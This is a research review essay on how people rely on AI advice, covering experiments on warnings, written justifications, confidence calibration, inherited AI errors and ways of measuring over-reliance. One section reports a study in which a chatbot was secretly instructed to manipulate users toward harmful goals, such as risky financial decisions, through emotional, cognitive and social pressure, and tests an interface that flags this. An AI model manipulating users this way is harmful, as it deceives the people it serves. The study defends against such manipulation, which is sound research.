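The 87% probably overstates how inattentive people were. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so they had little reason to keep reading. Some may also have read the instruction and decided not to give an answer they knew was wrong. In general, people spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is efficient, but it also means people look less closely when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

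Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. They would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73.3%). Final choices were right 75.1% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than twenty. People probably spent longer on the cases they found difficult, so this doesn't show that reading the explanations did harm.

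### Showing where an AI is weak

A system can also tell people what kinds of cases it tends to get wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 people who predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and four groups saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time:

- The first of these saw only the predictions.
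- Another also learned that the AI was 80% accurate overall.
- A third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction.
- The last saw the overall accuracy and how often the AI had been right about similar people.

To produce the figures for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict when the AI would be wrong. This model grouped people by characteristics associated with the AI's mistakes. Each group's figure was the share of its members whose income the AI had predicted correctly.

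Participants made better decisions with any of the three kinds of information about the AI's performance than with its predictions alone. The confidence scores and the figures for similar people also helped them judge when to trust the AI, and the figures for similar people helped slightly more. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have taught them how to use the numbers.

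Neither kind of figure could reveal all of the AI's mistakes. The researchers chose the cases so that the figures were misleadingly high for four of the AI's eight wrong predictions in the main task. The figures for the other four were below the AI's overall accuracy. Someone who rejected every prediction with a low figure and accepted all the others would still have accepted four wrong ones.

The second model was not very good at recognizing mistakes, either. In 66% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the AI was right, while guessing would have achieved about 50% on the balanced data used to train it. Better models could produce more useful figures, but people can use a low figure only to decide which predictions to examine more closely. They still need an independent way to check whether those predictions are right.

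## Warnings and written reasons as aids to rejecting bad advice

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes, or requiring them to write down why they accept its advice, gives them no information about the case in hand. Such aids can improve people's discrimination (d′) only by getting them to make better use of what they already know or can see for themselves. But an aid may just make people more suspicious of all advice, which changes only their acceptance bias (c).

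Many AI products carry a permanent disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, suggests that some users may stop noticing a disclaimer they see repeatedly, while others may take it as a sign of openness and trust the system more.

### Errors that outlast the AI

Bad advice can do harm even after people stop receiving it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose a fictional disease from images of tissue. Each image was a grid of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants saw an AI's diagnosis above each image. It was right for 50 of the 60 images but wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

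In an experiment with 199 people recruited online, those with the AI misdiagnosed 35% of these ten images, compared with 6% for those without it. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed everyone more images. People who had used the AI still misdiagnosed 18% of the 40/60 images, compared with 5% for the others. In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% once the AI was off. Half of the participants worked alone before using the AI, and their error rate still rose from 7% to 37% when they used it.

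Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from it. The results of the further experiment fit the second explanation better. If people only needed time to regain their attention, they should have made fewer errors as they kept working alone, but their errors did not fall significantly.

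Both experiments also included images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In one experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these images the way it had classified the 40/60 images, compared with 43% for people who had not used it. In the other, the figures were 74% and 53%. Inattention alone wouldn't push answers in the AI's direction.

This is not necessarily carelessness, since someone who sees a mostly reliable AI give the same unexpected diagnosis ten times may reasonably begin to doubt their own judgment. In the further experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

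The participants were not clinicians, and real diagnosis rarely involves just comparing two colours. The evidence about experts is much more limited. Vicente and Matute later cited a case study in which Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

### Telling people that the AI can be wrong

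Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, used the same task to test warnings in three experiments, varying what people read about the AI before they began. The first involved 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. Its true error rate was about 17%. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased.

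The table shows how often people followed the AI's wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice on images where the colours were equally close. The last column shows how often they made the same error as the AI after the AI was turned off.

| What people read beforehand | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Same error without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 7% |
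| Experiment 1: 80% correct | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing on accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |

Vicente and Matute recommend that developers highlight an AI's error rate, but the first experiment only weakly supports stating the error rate rather than the accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" followed significantly less bad advice than students who read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the AI phase. The effects of the two wordings did not differ significantly. Kim and Song, whose earlier work Vicente and Matute cite, found no difference between such wordings either.

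Knowing roughly how often the advice was wrong was also not enough to make students reject it. The students who had read nothing about accuracy followed more bad advice than either other group, even though their estimate afterwards, that 22% of the advice was wrong, was the closest to the truth.

The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Both estimates are imprecise, so the results conflict less than they seem to. A rough pooling of the two experiments suggests that the warning reduced how often people followed wrong advice by about 9 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 16) and reduced the errors that remained after the AI was off by about 12 points (5 to 18). The evidence that a warning reduces lasting errors is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it helps while the AI is on, although the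 lasting difference was not significant in the third experiment alone.

The warnings led people to reject very little additional good advice. In the second experiment, people rejected right advice equally often with and without the warning, and d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 with it. These figures suggest that a warning helps people distinguish wrong advice from right, rather than just making them reject more advice overall.

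However, the task makes warnings look more useful than they would be in some other settings. People could find the answer by looking at the image, so anyone whom the warning persuaded to ignore the AI would have done well. In the third experiment, 78 people had no AI and made about two errors on the first 60 images. People with the AI made about four, whether or not they had read the warning. By contrast, an expert who consults an AI because it detects things they miss would lose correct answers if a warning led them to ignore the AI.

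An explicit warning about bias can also make people less likely to trust a fair model, as happened in an experiment by Gaba and colleagues that Vicente and Matute cite.

### Having to write down a reason

People can read a warning once and forget it, but they can't skip a box that they have to fill in. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested such a requirement in an American university course on data science. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing educational data. The language model GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws:

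- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references
- a data source that was irrelevant to the project
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal

The main comparison involved 129 students. Of these, 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision. Both groups saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

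| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

Students became much better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones. Their acceptance of flawed suggestions fell to 41%, while their acceptance of sound ones rose slightly, though that rise could be due to chance. If the requirement had only made students more suspicious, their acceptance of sound suggestions would have fallen too, to about 60%.

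A third group, of 62 students, could accept all eight suggestions at once, reject all of them, or accept some, much as in commercial writing tools. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could not select more than one suggestion. The researchers could therefore use only this group's initial choices of all, none, or some.

Initially, 32% of this group accepted every suggestion, as did 31% of those who had to decide on each one separately. The extra clicks alone apparently didn't make students more selective. Among those who had to write reasons, 16% accepted every suggestion, but the evidence for this difference is borderline.

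It is less clear why writing reasons helped. Students who had to write them also took longer. Among those who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was nearly five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time and effort may explain the result, and suggest a comparison with students who have to write something that doesn't involve evaluating the suggestions.

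The students' reasons were often shallow. Many accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same comment under several suggestions. Even students who correctly rejected a suggestion often gave reasons that had little to do with its flaw. Twenty-four students rejected the dubious theory because it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory or its sources might be false. A student who rejects a theory just because it contradicts their hypothesis will also reject genuine counterevidence, so the measured d′ probably overstates how well these students could spot a fabrication.

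Tao and colleagues point out that asking people for reasons lets them apply what they know but doesn't teach them anything new. They worry that it may mostly help students who are already well prepared. That would favor experts, but the researchers did not measure participants' knowledge of the subject.

In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice misled many physicians even though they had to write down evidence. The requirement may still have prevented some errors, but everyone in the trial had to meet it, so there was no group without it for comparison.

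Half of the suggestions the students received were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. With a better assistant, people would catch fewer mistakes for the same time spent writing reasons. Requiring written reasons therefore makes most sense for decisions where a single mistake would have serious consequences.

### Correcting for a misleading confidence score

A confidence score can differ from one suggestion to the next, unlike a warning or a request for reasons. But many AI systems report confidence that is too high or too low for their accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether telling people about this mismatch helps. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer.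 The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

In the first of two experiments, each with 126 people, nobody was told how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI realized it was overconfident. People with the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers more often than people with the well-calibrated AI did, and the advice raised their accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 for the well-calibrated group. People with the underconfident AI ignored more of its right answers and gained 6.5 points.

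In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on the correct answers during ten practice tasks. Now 74% of the people with the overconfident AI recognized the problem. The table compares how people used that AI in the two experiments:

| Overconfident AI | Without disclosure and feedback | With both |
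|---|---|---|
| Misuse (switching to wrong answers) | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse (not switching to right answers) | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The small difference in accuracy gain was not significant. The disuse figures seem to include tasks where the participant had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch, which would exaggerate disuse. If so, helpful switches fell from about 5.6 to 4.1 per person over 30 tasks. The accuracy gains then imply that harmful switches fell from about 3.5 to 1.7, nearly the same amount.

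These counts also allow a rough estimate of how well people told good advice from bad, assuming that people working alone were equally good at the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong. Estimated discrimination (d′) rose only from about 0.5 to 0.7, while the response criterion (c) moved from about −0.5 to +0.2, so the main effect was greater reluctance to follow the AI.

The results for the underconfident AI suggest that people took the disclosure as a reason to distrust the AI rather than as a correction to its stated confidence. Learning that the AI was better than it sounded should have encouraged them to follow it. Yet they ignored its right answers about as often as before, and their trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. The feedback alone can't explain the fall, since people with the well-calibrated AI got the same kind of feedback and their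 trust hardly changed.

The disclosure's wording may have worsened the results for the overconfident AI. The researchers' example was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The comparison is also between two separate experiments, so the disclosure was not randomly assigned.

Later findings on learning from practice are more encouraging. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned from experience to adjust for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one whose higher confidence signalled lower accuracy.

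Accurate confidence scores can also help. *Engaging with AI* reports that showing the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

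An inflated confidence score may also affect how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. Among overconfident people, this improved the self-assessment of those who were more confident than the AI but worsened it for those who were less confident. An AI that overstates its confidence would put more people in the second group.

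### Flagging manipulative replies

Some bad advice is deliberate, because whoever sets up a chatbot can instruct it to steer people towards a hidden goal. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that exposes such steering during the conversation. The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics. The researchers had secretly instructed it to promote a harmful goal, for example by nudging people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money.

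After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each reply that used a manipulative tactic had a tag identifying it as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. The other 250 had the same kind of conversation without the notice, tags or explanations.

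Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a statement related to the chatbot's goal on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief moved 15.3 points in the chatbot's direction without the flags and 3.3 points with them. The flags also lowered ratings of the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and raised ratings of bias in its advice from 4.3 to 5.6.

Smith and colleagues asked participants whether they planned to act on the advice but did not observe what they did, so the experiment does not show whether the flags changed decisions. The flags reduced this intention by about half a standard deviation, compared with more than 0.8 for ratings of the chatbot's ethics and intentions. Participants also knew from the interface that the chatbot was trying to influence them, so some may have been reluctant to admit that it had succeeded.

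Most people did not confront the chatbot. About 40% of the messages from people with the interface showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often moved further towards its goal, but this may be because people who already agreed with it had less reason to argue.

Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the flags helped people tell manipulative replies from honest ones or just made them more suspicious in general. Testing this would also require an honest chatbot and, ideally, some false flags on its replies. One result suggests that some of the suspicion extended to other AI assistants. By the end of the study, after everyone had learned about the hidden goal, belief that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind had fallen further among people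 who had seen the flags.

The flags were also unusually reliable, because they came from the chatbot's own plan. Before writing each reply, it recorded which tactic and goal it would use, if any. A tool for ordinary chatbots would have to detect manipulation from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried this with a language model, its labels hardly matched those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. Flags from such a detector would often be wrong, and users would have to judge the flags as well as the advice.

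## How to tell calibrated reliance from excessive reliance

Warnings, flags and written reasons are meant to reduce excessive reliance, so anyone testing them needs a way to recognize it. To interpret how often people accept wrong advice, a tester needs to know what those people would have answered alone, how often the system errs, how serious each mistake is, and whether the advice counted as wrong really was wrong.

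### What people would have answered anyway

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify 216 images twice. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes into two types. Everyone worked alone the first time and, in a later session, saw suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time.

| | Right suggestions (22,554) | Wrong suggestions (5,742) |
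|---|---|---|
| Gave the suggested answer without the AI | 66% | 33% |
| Gave the suggested answer with the AI | 86% | 45% |

People accepted 86% of the right suggestions and 45% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.18 and a c of −0.47. They weren't following the AI blindly, even though accepting 45% of wrong suggestions sounds like serious over-reliance on its own. Much of their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones came from what they already knew, since the same calculation gives a d′ of 0.86 for their answers before they saw any advice.

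People accepted 2,595 wrong suggestions, but in 1,270 of those cases they had already given the same answer alone. In the other 1,325, they switched to the AI's wrong answer, though this number overstates the AI's influence. In 637 separate cases, people dropped a wrong answer although the AI suggested the same one. That was probably ordinary inconsistency, which must also explain some of the 1,325 switches. Overall, people gave the AI's wrong answer 688 more times after seeing it than they had alone, an increase of 12 percentage points.

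The AI may have done somewhat more harm than that, because people had more practice by the second session and might otherwise have improved. A group that worked alone both times would have shown how much people improved from practice.

Many studies lack such a baseline. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 54 did not compare people using AI with people working without it. In one part of their face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues did ask people to answer before seeing the AI's advice. In 26% of the cases where the advice was wrong, people had already made the same mistake.

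Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis compare three definitions. If someone gives a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same one and keeps it, the traditional definition counts this as over-reliance. The second, which uses relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, leaves the case out. The third, based on how far technology dominates the user, classes it as "detrimental reliance". It also uses "beneficial over-reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

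When most of an AI's advice is right, people can score higher on "appropriate reliance" just by accepting more of it. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), this score, the share of cases in which people accepted a right suggestion or rejected a wrong one, rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when people saw more detailed advice with explanations. They had not become better at telling right advice from wrong, but they followed the AI more often. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%.

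Researchers should therefore report separately how often people accept right suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones, alongside the answers people give without AI. They also need to set when the AI is right independently of the participant's answer. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, the AI always recommended the option that the participant had not chosen, so it was right only when the participant was wrong. Comparing how often people switched after right and wrong advice can't show how sensitive they are to the AI's accuracy, because the two groups also differed in whether they knew the answer. The last conversation in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments had the same limitation.

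### The same reviewer at two error rates

Reviewer B, from the earlier example, rejects 60% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. Here is what happens if B judges 1,000 suggestions from a system that is wrong half the time, and 1,000 from one that is wrong 5% of the time:

| | Half are wrong | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 300 of 500 | 30 of 50 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
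| Rejections that are correct | 300 of 350 (86%) | 30 of 125 (24%) |
| Accepted suggestions that are wrong | 200 of 650 (31%) | 20 of 875 (2%) |

B has the same skill and threshold in both columns. B's rejections look very reliable in a test with many planted errors, but at work, with a better system, three out of four would be mistakes. B would make 885 good decisions there, compared with 950 from accepting everything. B's scepticism would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion did more than about 3.2 times the harm of rejecting a right one (95 ÷ 30).

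These rates are close to those of real experts. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked its ratings caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, 81% of their objections would be justified if half the outputs were wrong, but only 19% if 5% were wrong. Experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so researchers can make reviewers look better or worse by planting bigger or smaller errors.

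How often people catch errors also depends on how common the errors are. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a 2013 study of mammography, readers missed some cancers when 1% of cases had cancer but found those same cancers when 50% did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label data, who missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Combining several people's judgements usually helped, but not where each person missed more than half of the targets. For example, if three reviewers each independently catch 40% of errors, a majority vote catches only 35%.

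People may miss an AI system's errors more often when those errors are rare. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to decide whether an image contained a T among similar L-like shapes. A simulated model drew a box around the shape it identified as a T, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. When the box was around an L and there was no T, workers only had to look inside the box to notice the mistake. Nearly all of them noticed it when the model was often wrong, but they did significantly worse when it was 95% accurate.

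When the model failed to draw a box around a T, workers found it less than 70% of the time on average, whatever the model's accuracy. Workers in a separate experiment without boxes found about 74% of the targets. The comparison isn't randomized, but the workers with boxes had to meet a stricter quality requirement, so lower ability probably doesn't explain their worse performance.

Looking less carefully for rare errors may be sensible. Suppose half of all suggestions are wrong, and accepting a wrong one is as bad as rejecting a right one. With the best threshold, someone who can tell right from wrong suggestions as well as B can would accept 22% of the wrong ones. If only 5% of suggestions are wrong, they would accept 88% of the wrong ones, because a stricter threshold would reject too many right suggestions. If accepting a wrong suggestion is five times as bad as rejecting a right one,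 still with 5% wrong, they would accept 54%. So a person who accepts a large share of wrong advice may be doing as well as their ability to tell it from right advice allows.

Tests with many planted errors can estimate how well people tell correct AI suggestions from incorrect ones. To learn how many errors people will catch at work, however, researchers should randomly assign some participants to receive suggestions with a realistic error rate.

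### Reasonable decisions with bad outcomes

Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, with two possible answers per case and independent errors. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 27 of them. If the doctor has no way to tell which seven disagreements the AI gets wrong, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. The doctor will then give up seven correct answers, and a researcher who looks only at those cases will see a doctor who always accepts bad advice.

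Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call reliance outcome-graded when it is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. Following such advice isn't over-reliance, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

The doctor could often tell the cases apart by looking more closely, but checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which someone checks nine figures in a financial draft. Each check takes three minutes, so checking everything takes 27. An error that slips through wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every figure saves time on average only if the error rate is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. Below that rate, skipping the checks is the better choice, even though the reviewer will sometimes miss an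 error. The paper tested this rule on an AI reviewer, not on people. The AI checked more as the stated error rate rose, but it didn't follow the rule.

People can use this argument to excuse excessive reliance. The 4.5% threshold assumes that an error wastes ten hours. If an error could kill a patient, almost any amount of checking would be worthwhile. Researchers should state how much harm they assume an error does before the experiment, because afterwards they could easily choose numbers that make participants look sensible or careless.

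### Following too often or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements between a person and the AI in which the person goes with the AI's answer. To measure how good the person's strategy is, the paper compares them with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right.

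In a simplified example, a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases with two possible answers. In 60 of them, details of the case make it 90% likely that the AI is right. In the other 40, there is only a 20% chance. The person follows the AI in 50 of the 60 and in 20 of the 40. The expected results are:

| Strategy | Times the AI is followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 0 | 38 |
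| Always follow the AI | 100 | 62 |
| The person | 70 | 66 |
| Ideal choice of cases, but following the AI 70 times | 70 | 80 |
| Ideal | 60 | 86 |

The better of the two simple policies, which Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline, gives 62 correct answers. The ideal, or rational benchmark, gives 86. Judging each disagreement on its merits can therefore add at most 24 correct answers, and the person has gained only four.

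The person misses the remaining 20 correct answers for two reasons. First, they follow the AI 70 times instead of 60. Even someone who chose the best 70 cases would get only 80 right, so following the AI too often loses six answers, which is called the reliance loss. Second, the person follows the AI in the wrong cases, which loses another 14 answers, called the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the possible gain, here 25% and 58%.

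Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure the same person's decisions differently. The AI can be expected to be right in 62 of the disagreements, and the person switches to its answer in 49 of those, so relative AI reliance is 79%. The person is right in the other 38 and keeps the answer in 17 of them, so relative self-reliance is 45%. These figures show that the person keeps too few right answers, but not how much of this comes from following the AI too often. They also set an impossible target of 100% on both measures, when the ideal decision-maker in this example would score 87% and 84%. The doctor who sensibly followed the better AI in every disagreement would score 100% and 0%.

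The distinction mattered when Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good unless it also helped them choose when to follow it.

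In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so their failure to improve on the AI is weak evidence of poor judgement. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own answer first came closer to the right amount of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to rely on the AI.

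To apply the framework, researchers need each person's answer before the advice and the probability that the AI is right in each case. They can't observe that probability when no two cases are alike, so Guo and colleagues' main analysis uses the actual outcomes instead. This in effect gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight, which exaggerates how much a real person could have gained and partly brings back the problem of judging by outcomes. Guo and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

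Even with perfect probabilities, a large discrimination loss doesn't prove carelessness, because the clues may be too subtle for anyone to use. The framework covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit a dermatologist who moves a slider part of the way towards the AI's estimate. It also doesn't distinguish people who misjudge the AI from people who misjudge themselves.

One usable definition of excessive reliance is following the AI more often than the best strategy would, given the error rates and the stakes. By this definition, following a lot of wrong advice is not necessarily excessive, and a person who rejects most wrong advice may still rely on the AI too much if it is inaccurate enough.

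### What questionnaires can establish

Of the 140 healthcare studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those asked people to rate their own trust. The most widely used trust questionnaire in AI research is one that Jian and colleagues wrote for automation more than 20 years ago. Seven of its 12 items are about trust and five are about distrust. Many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all 12 into a single score.

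Scharowski and colleagues tested whether a single score can measure both trust and distrust. They showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car, each working well in one video and badly in another. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single score fitted people's answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one measure of misfit was still 0.103, when it should have been below 0.06.

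The trust and distrust scores were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70), but they were not simple opposites. Someone who is willing to use a system but watches it closely might score 6 out of 7 on both, while someone with no strong opinion might score 4 on both. A single combined score would hide this important difference, because it would be 4.3 for the first person and 4.0 for the second. The distrust items may also correlate with each other partly because all five are negatively worded.

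The questionnaire distinguished a good system from an obviously bad one, which is a minimum requirement. This result doesn't show that trust scores reveal whether people act sensibly, because the participants only watched videos and had no advice to accept or reject. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, participants received suggestions from an AI. Those who reported more trust gained more from right suggestions (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong ones (−0.39). Their trust ratings reflected how readily they followed the AI, not whether they followed it at the right times.

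Rehman tried to measure calibration with a questionnaire. In 2026, 342 people in South Korea each picked an AI system they had used and rated how much they trusted it, whether their trust matched its performance, and how much they relied on it. Those who trusted their system more were more likely to say their trust matched its performance (a correlation of 0.63), and those who said so reported relying on it more.

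The survey can't show whether trust was calibrated, because it measured people's opinions but not how well the systems performed. Suppose two people strongly trust their systems and say this trust is justified, but one system is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Their questionnaires would be identical, but they can't both be well calibrated. Rehman did not record which systems people chose, so nobody can look up the performance afterwards. He acknowledges that people who trust a system may feel confident about their trust even if it is excessive.

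Researchers can learn more by asking questions that have a correct answer. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) asked people how many tasks they had answered correctly and subtracted the true number, so a positive result meant that people had overrated themselves. Matzen and colleagues asked workers to estimate the AI's accuracy. When the model was right half the time, workers who overestimated its accuracy gave correct answers on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for workers who estimated its accuracy correctly.

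To find out whether people know which suggestions to doubt, researchers need to ask them how likely each suggestion is to be right, not just for an overall estimate. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the suggestions they rate as 80% likely to be right will be right. They also have to give different ratings to different suggestions, because someone who says "95%" every time about a 95%-accurate system is perfectly calibrated on average but hasn't distinguished the errors from the correct suggestions.

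### Disputed answers, cover stories and small numbers

All these measures assume that the experimenters know which suggestions are wrong, but Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no single correct answer. If 3 of 20 supposedly wrong suggestions are actually defensible, a perfect judge will accept 15% of the "wrong" advice and appear to over-rely on the system. Rejecting a wrong suggestion isn't necessarily a success either. Yan notes that people who reject misleading advice may choose the experts' answer or make a different mistake.

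As with the first-responder recordings, other experts could judge the cases without seeing the AI's suggestions. Researchers could then publish how much those experts agree and analyse the disputed cases separately. They should also score people's final answers, not just whether they accepted the advice.

Experiments with simulated AI have a different problem, because they work only if participants believe the cover story. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI. Peters and Scharlau excluded current and former computer science students from their laboratory sessions because these students were less likely to be convinced. That may have been necessary, but it removed people who know more about how AI fails. Participants who suspect a trick may also look for errors that they would not look for at work.

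Simulation has the important advantage of making right and wrong suggestions easier to compare fairly, because a real system's errors often fall on cases that people also find hard. Peters and Scharlau made their AI wrong at random, and people working alone did equally well on the images it later got right and those it got wrong. Researchers can get some of the benefits of both real and simulated systems by collecting a real system's mistakes and showing each case with the mistaken suggestion to some people and with a corrected one to others. They can also tell participants that some suggestions are wrong, without saying which.

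Realistic error rates make it harder to collect enough data on how people respond to wrong suggestions. In Matzen and colleagues' most accurate condition, each person saw 120 images but only six model errors, two of each type. If someone would accept half of all wrong suggestions in the long run, their measured rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points in a test with ten wrong suggestions, and by about 7 in a test with 50. But at an error rate of 5%, a person has to judge about 1,000 cases to see 50 wrong suggestions. Peters and Scharlau partly get around this with a statistical model that uses data from the whole group to help estimate each person's d′ and c, and that shows greater uncertainty where there are fewer errors.

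Experts are also hard to recruit, but researchers can learn more from each one by testing them on more wrong suggestions. With one wrong suggestion per trainer, the 8 rejections out of 17 left a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. If the same trainers had each judged 50 wrong suggestions, and their true rejection rates varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for the average would have been about 11 points. Adding more cases per trainer would then help little, because the remaining uncertainty would come mostly from differences between trainers, and only testing more trainers could reduce that uncertainty.

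### An experiment that would answer the question

A better version of the first-responder experiment might use 40 trainers and 500 one-minute clips of trainees. Before it starts, a separate panel of trainers would watch the clips without the system and decide whether to raise the stress, lower it or leave it unchanged. The panel would also agree on how serious each kind of mistake is. The researchers would measure how often the real stress estimate is wrong and collect examples of its errors.

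Each trainer would then judge 100 clips without a suggestion and 400 with one, in short sessions over several weeks. The researchers would rotate the clips so that some trainers saw a given clip with a right suggestion, others with a wrong one and others with none. On average, eight trainers would judge each clip unaided, which is enough for a rough baseline. Some suggestions would be to lower the stress, so that a trainer who simply dislikes adding sirens would not look like a good judge of advice.

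Half of the trainers would work with the system's real error rate. If that were 5%, each would see 20 wrong suggestions out of 400. The other half would each see 100, a rate of 25%. The extra errors would give more precise estimates of discrimination, and comparing the two groups would show whether people become less careful when errors are rare. In some sessions, trainers would decide before seeing the suggestion, so that the researchers could calculate the losses that Guo and colleagues describe.

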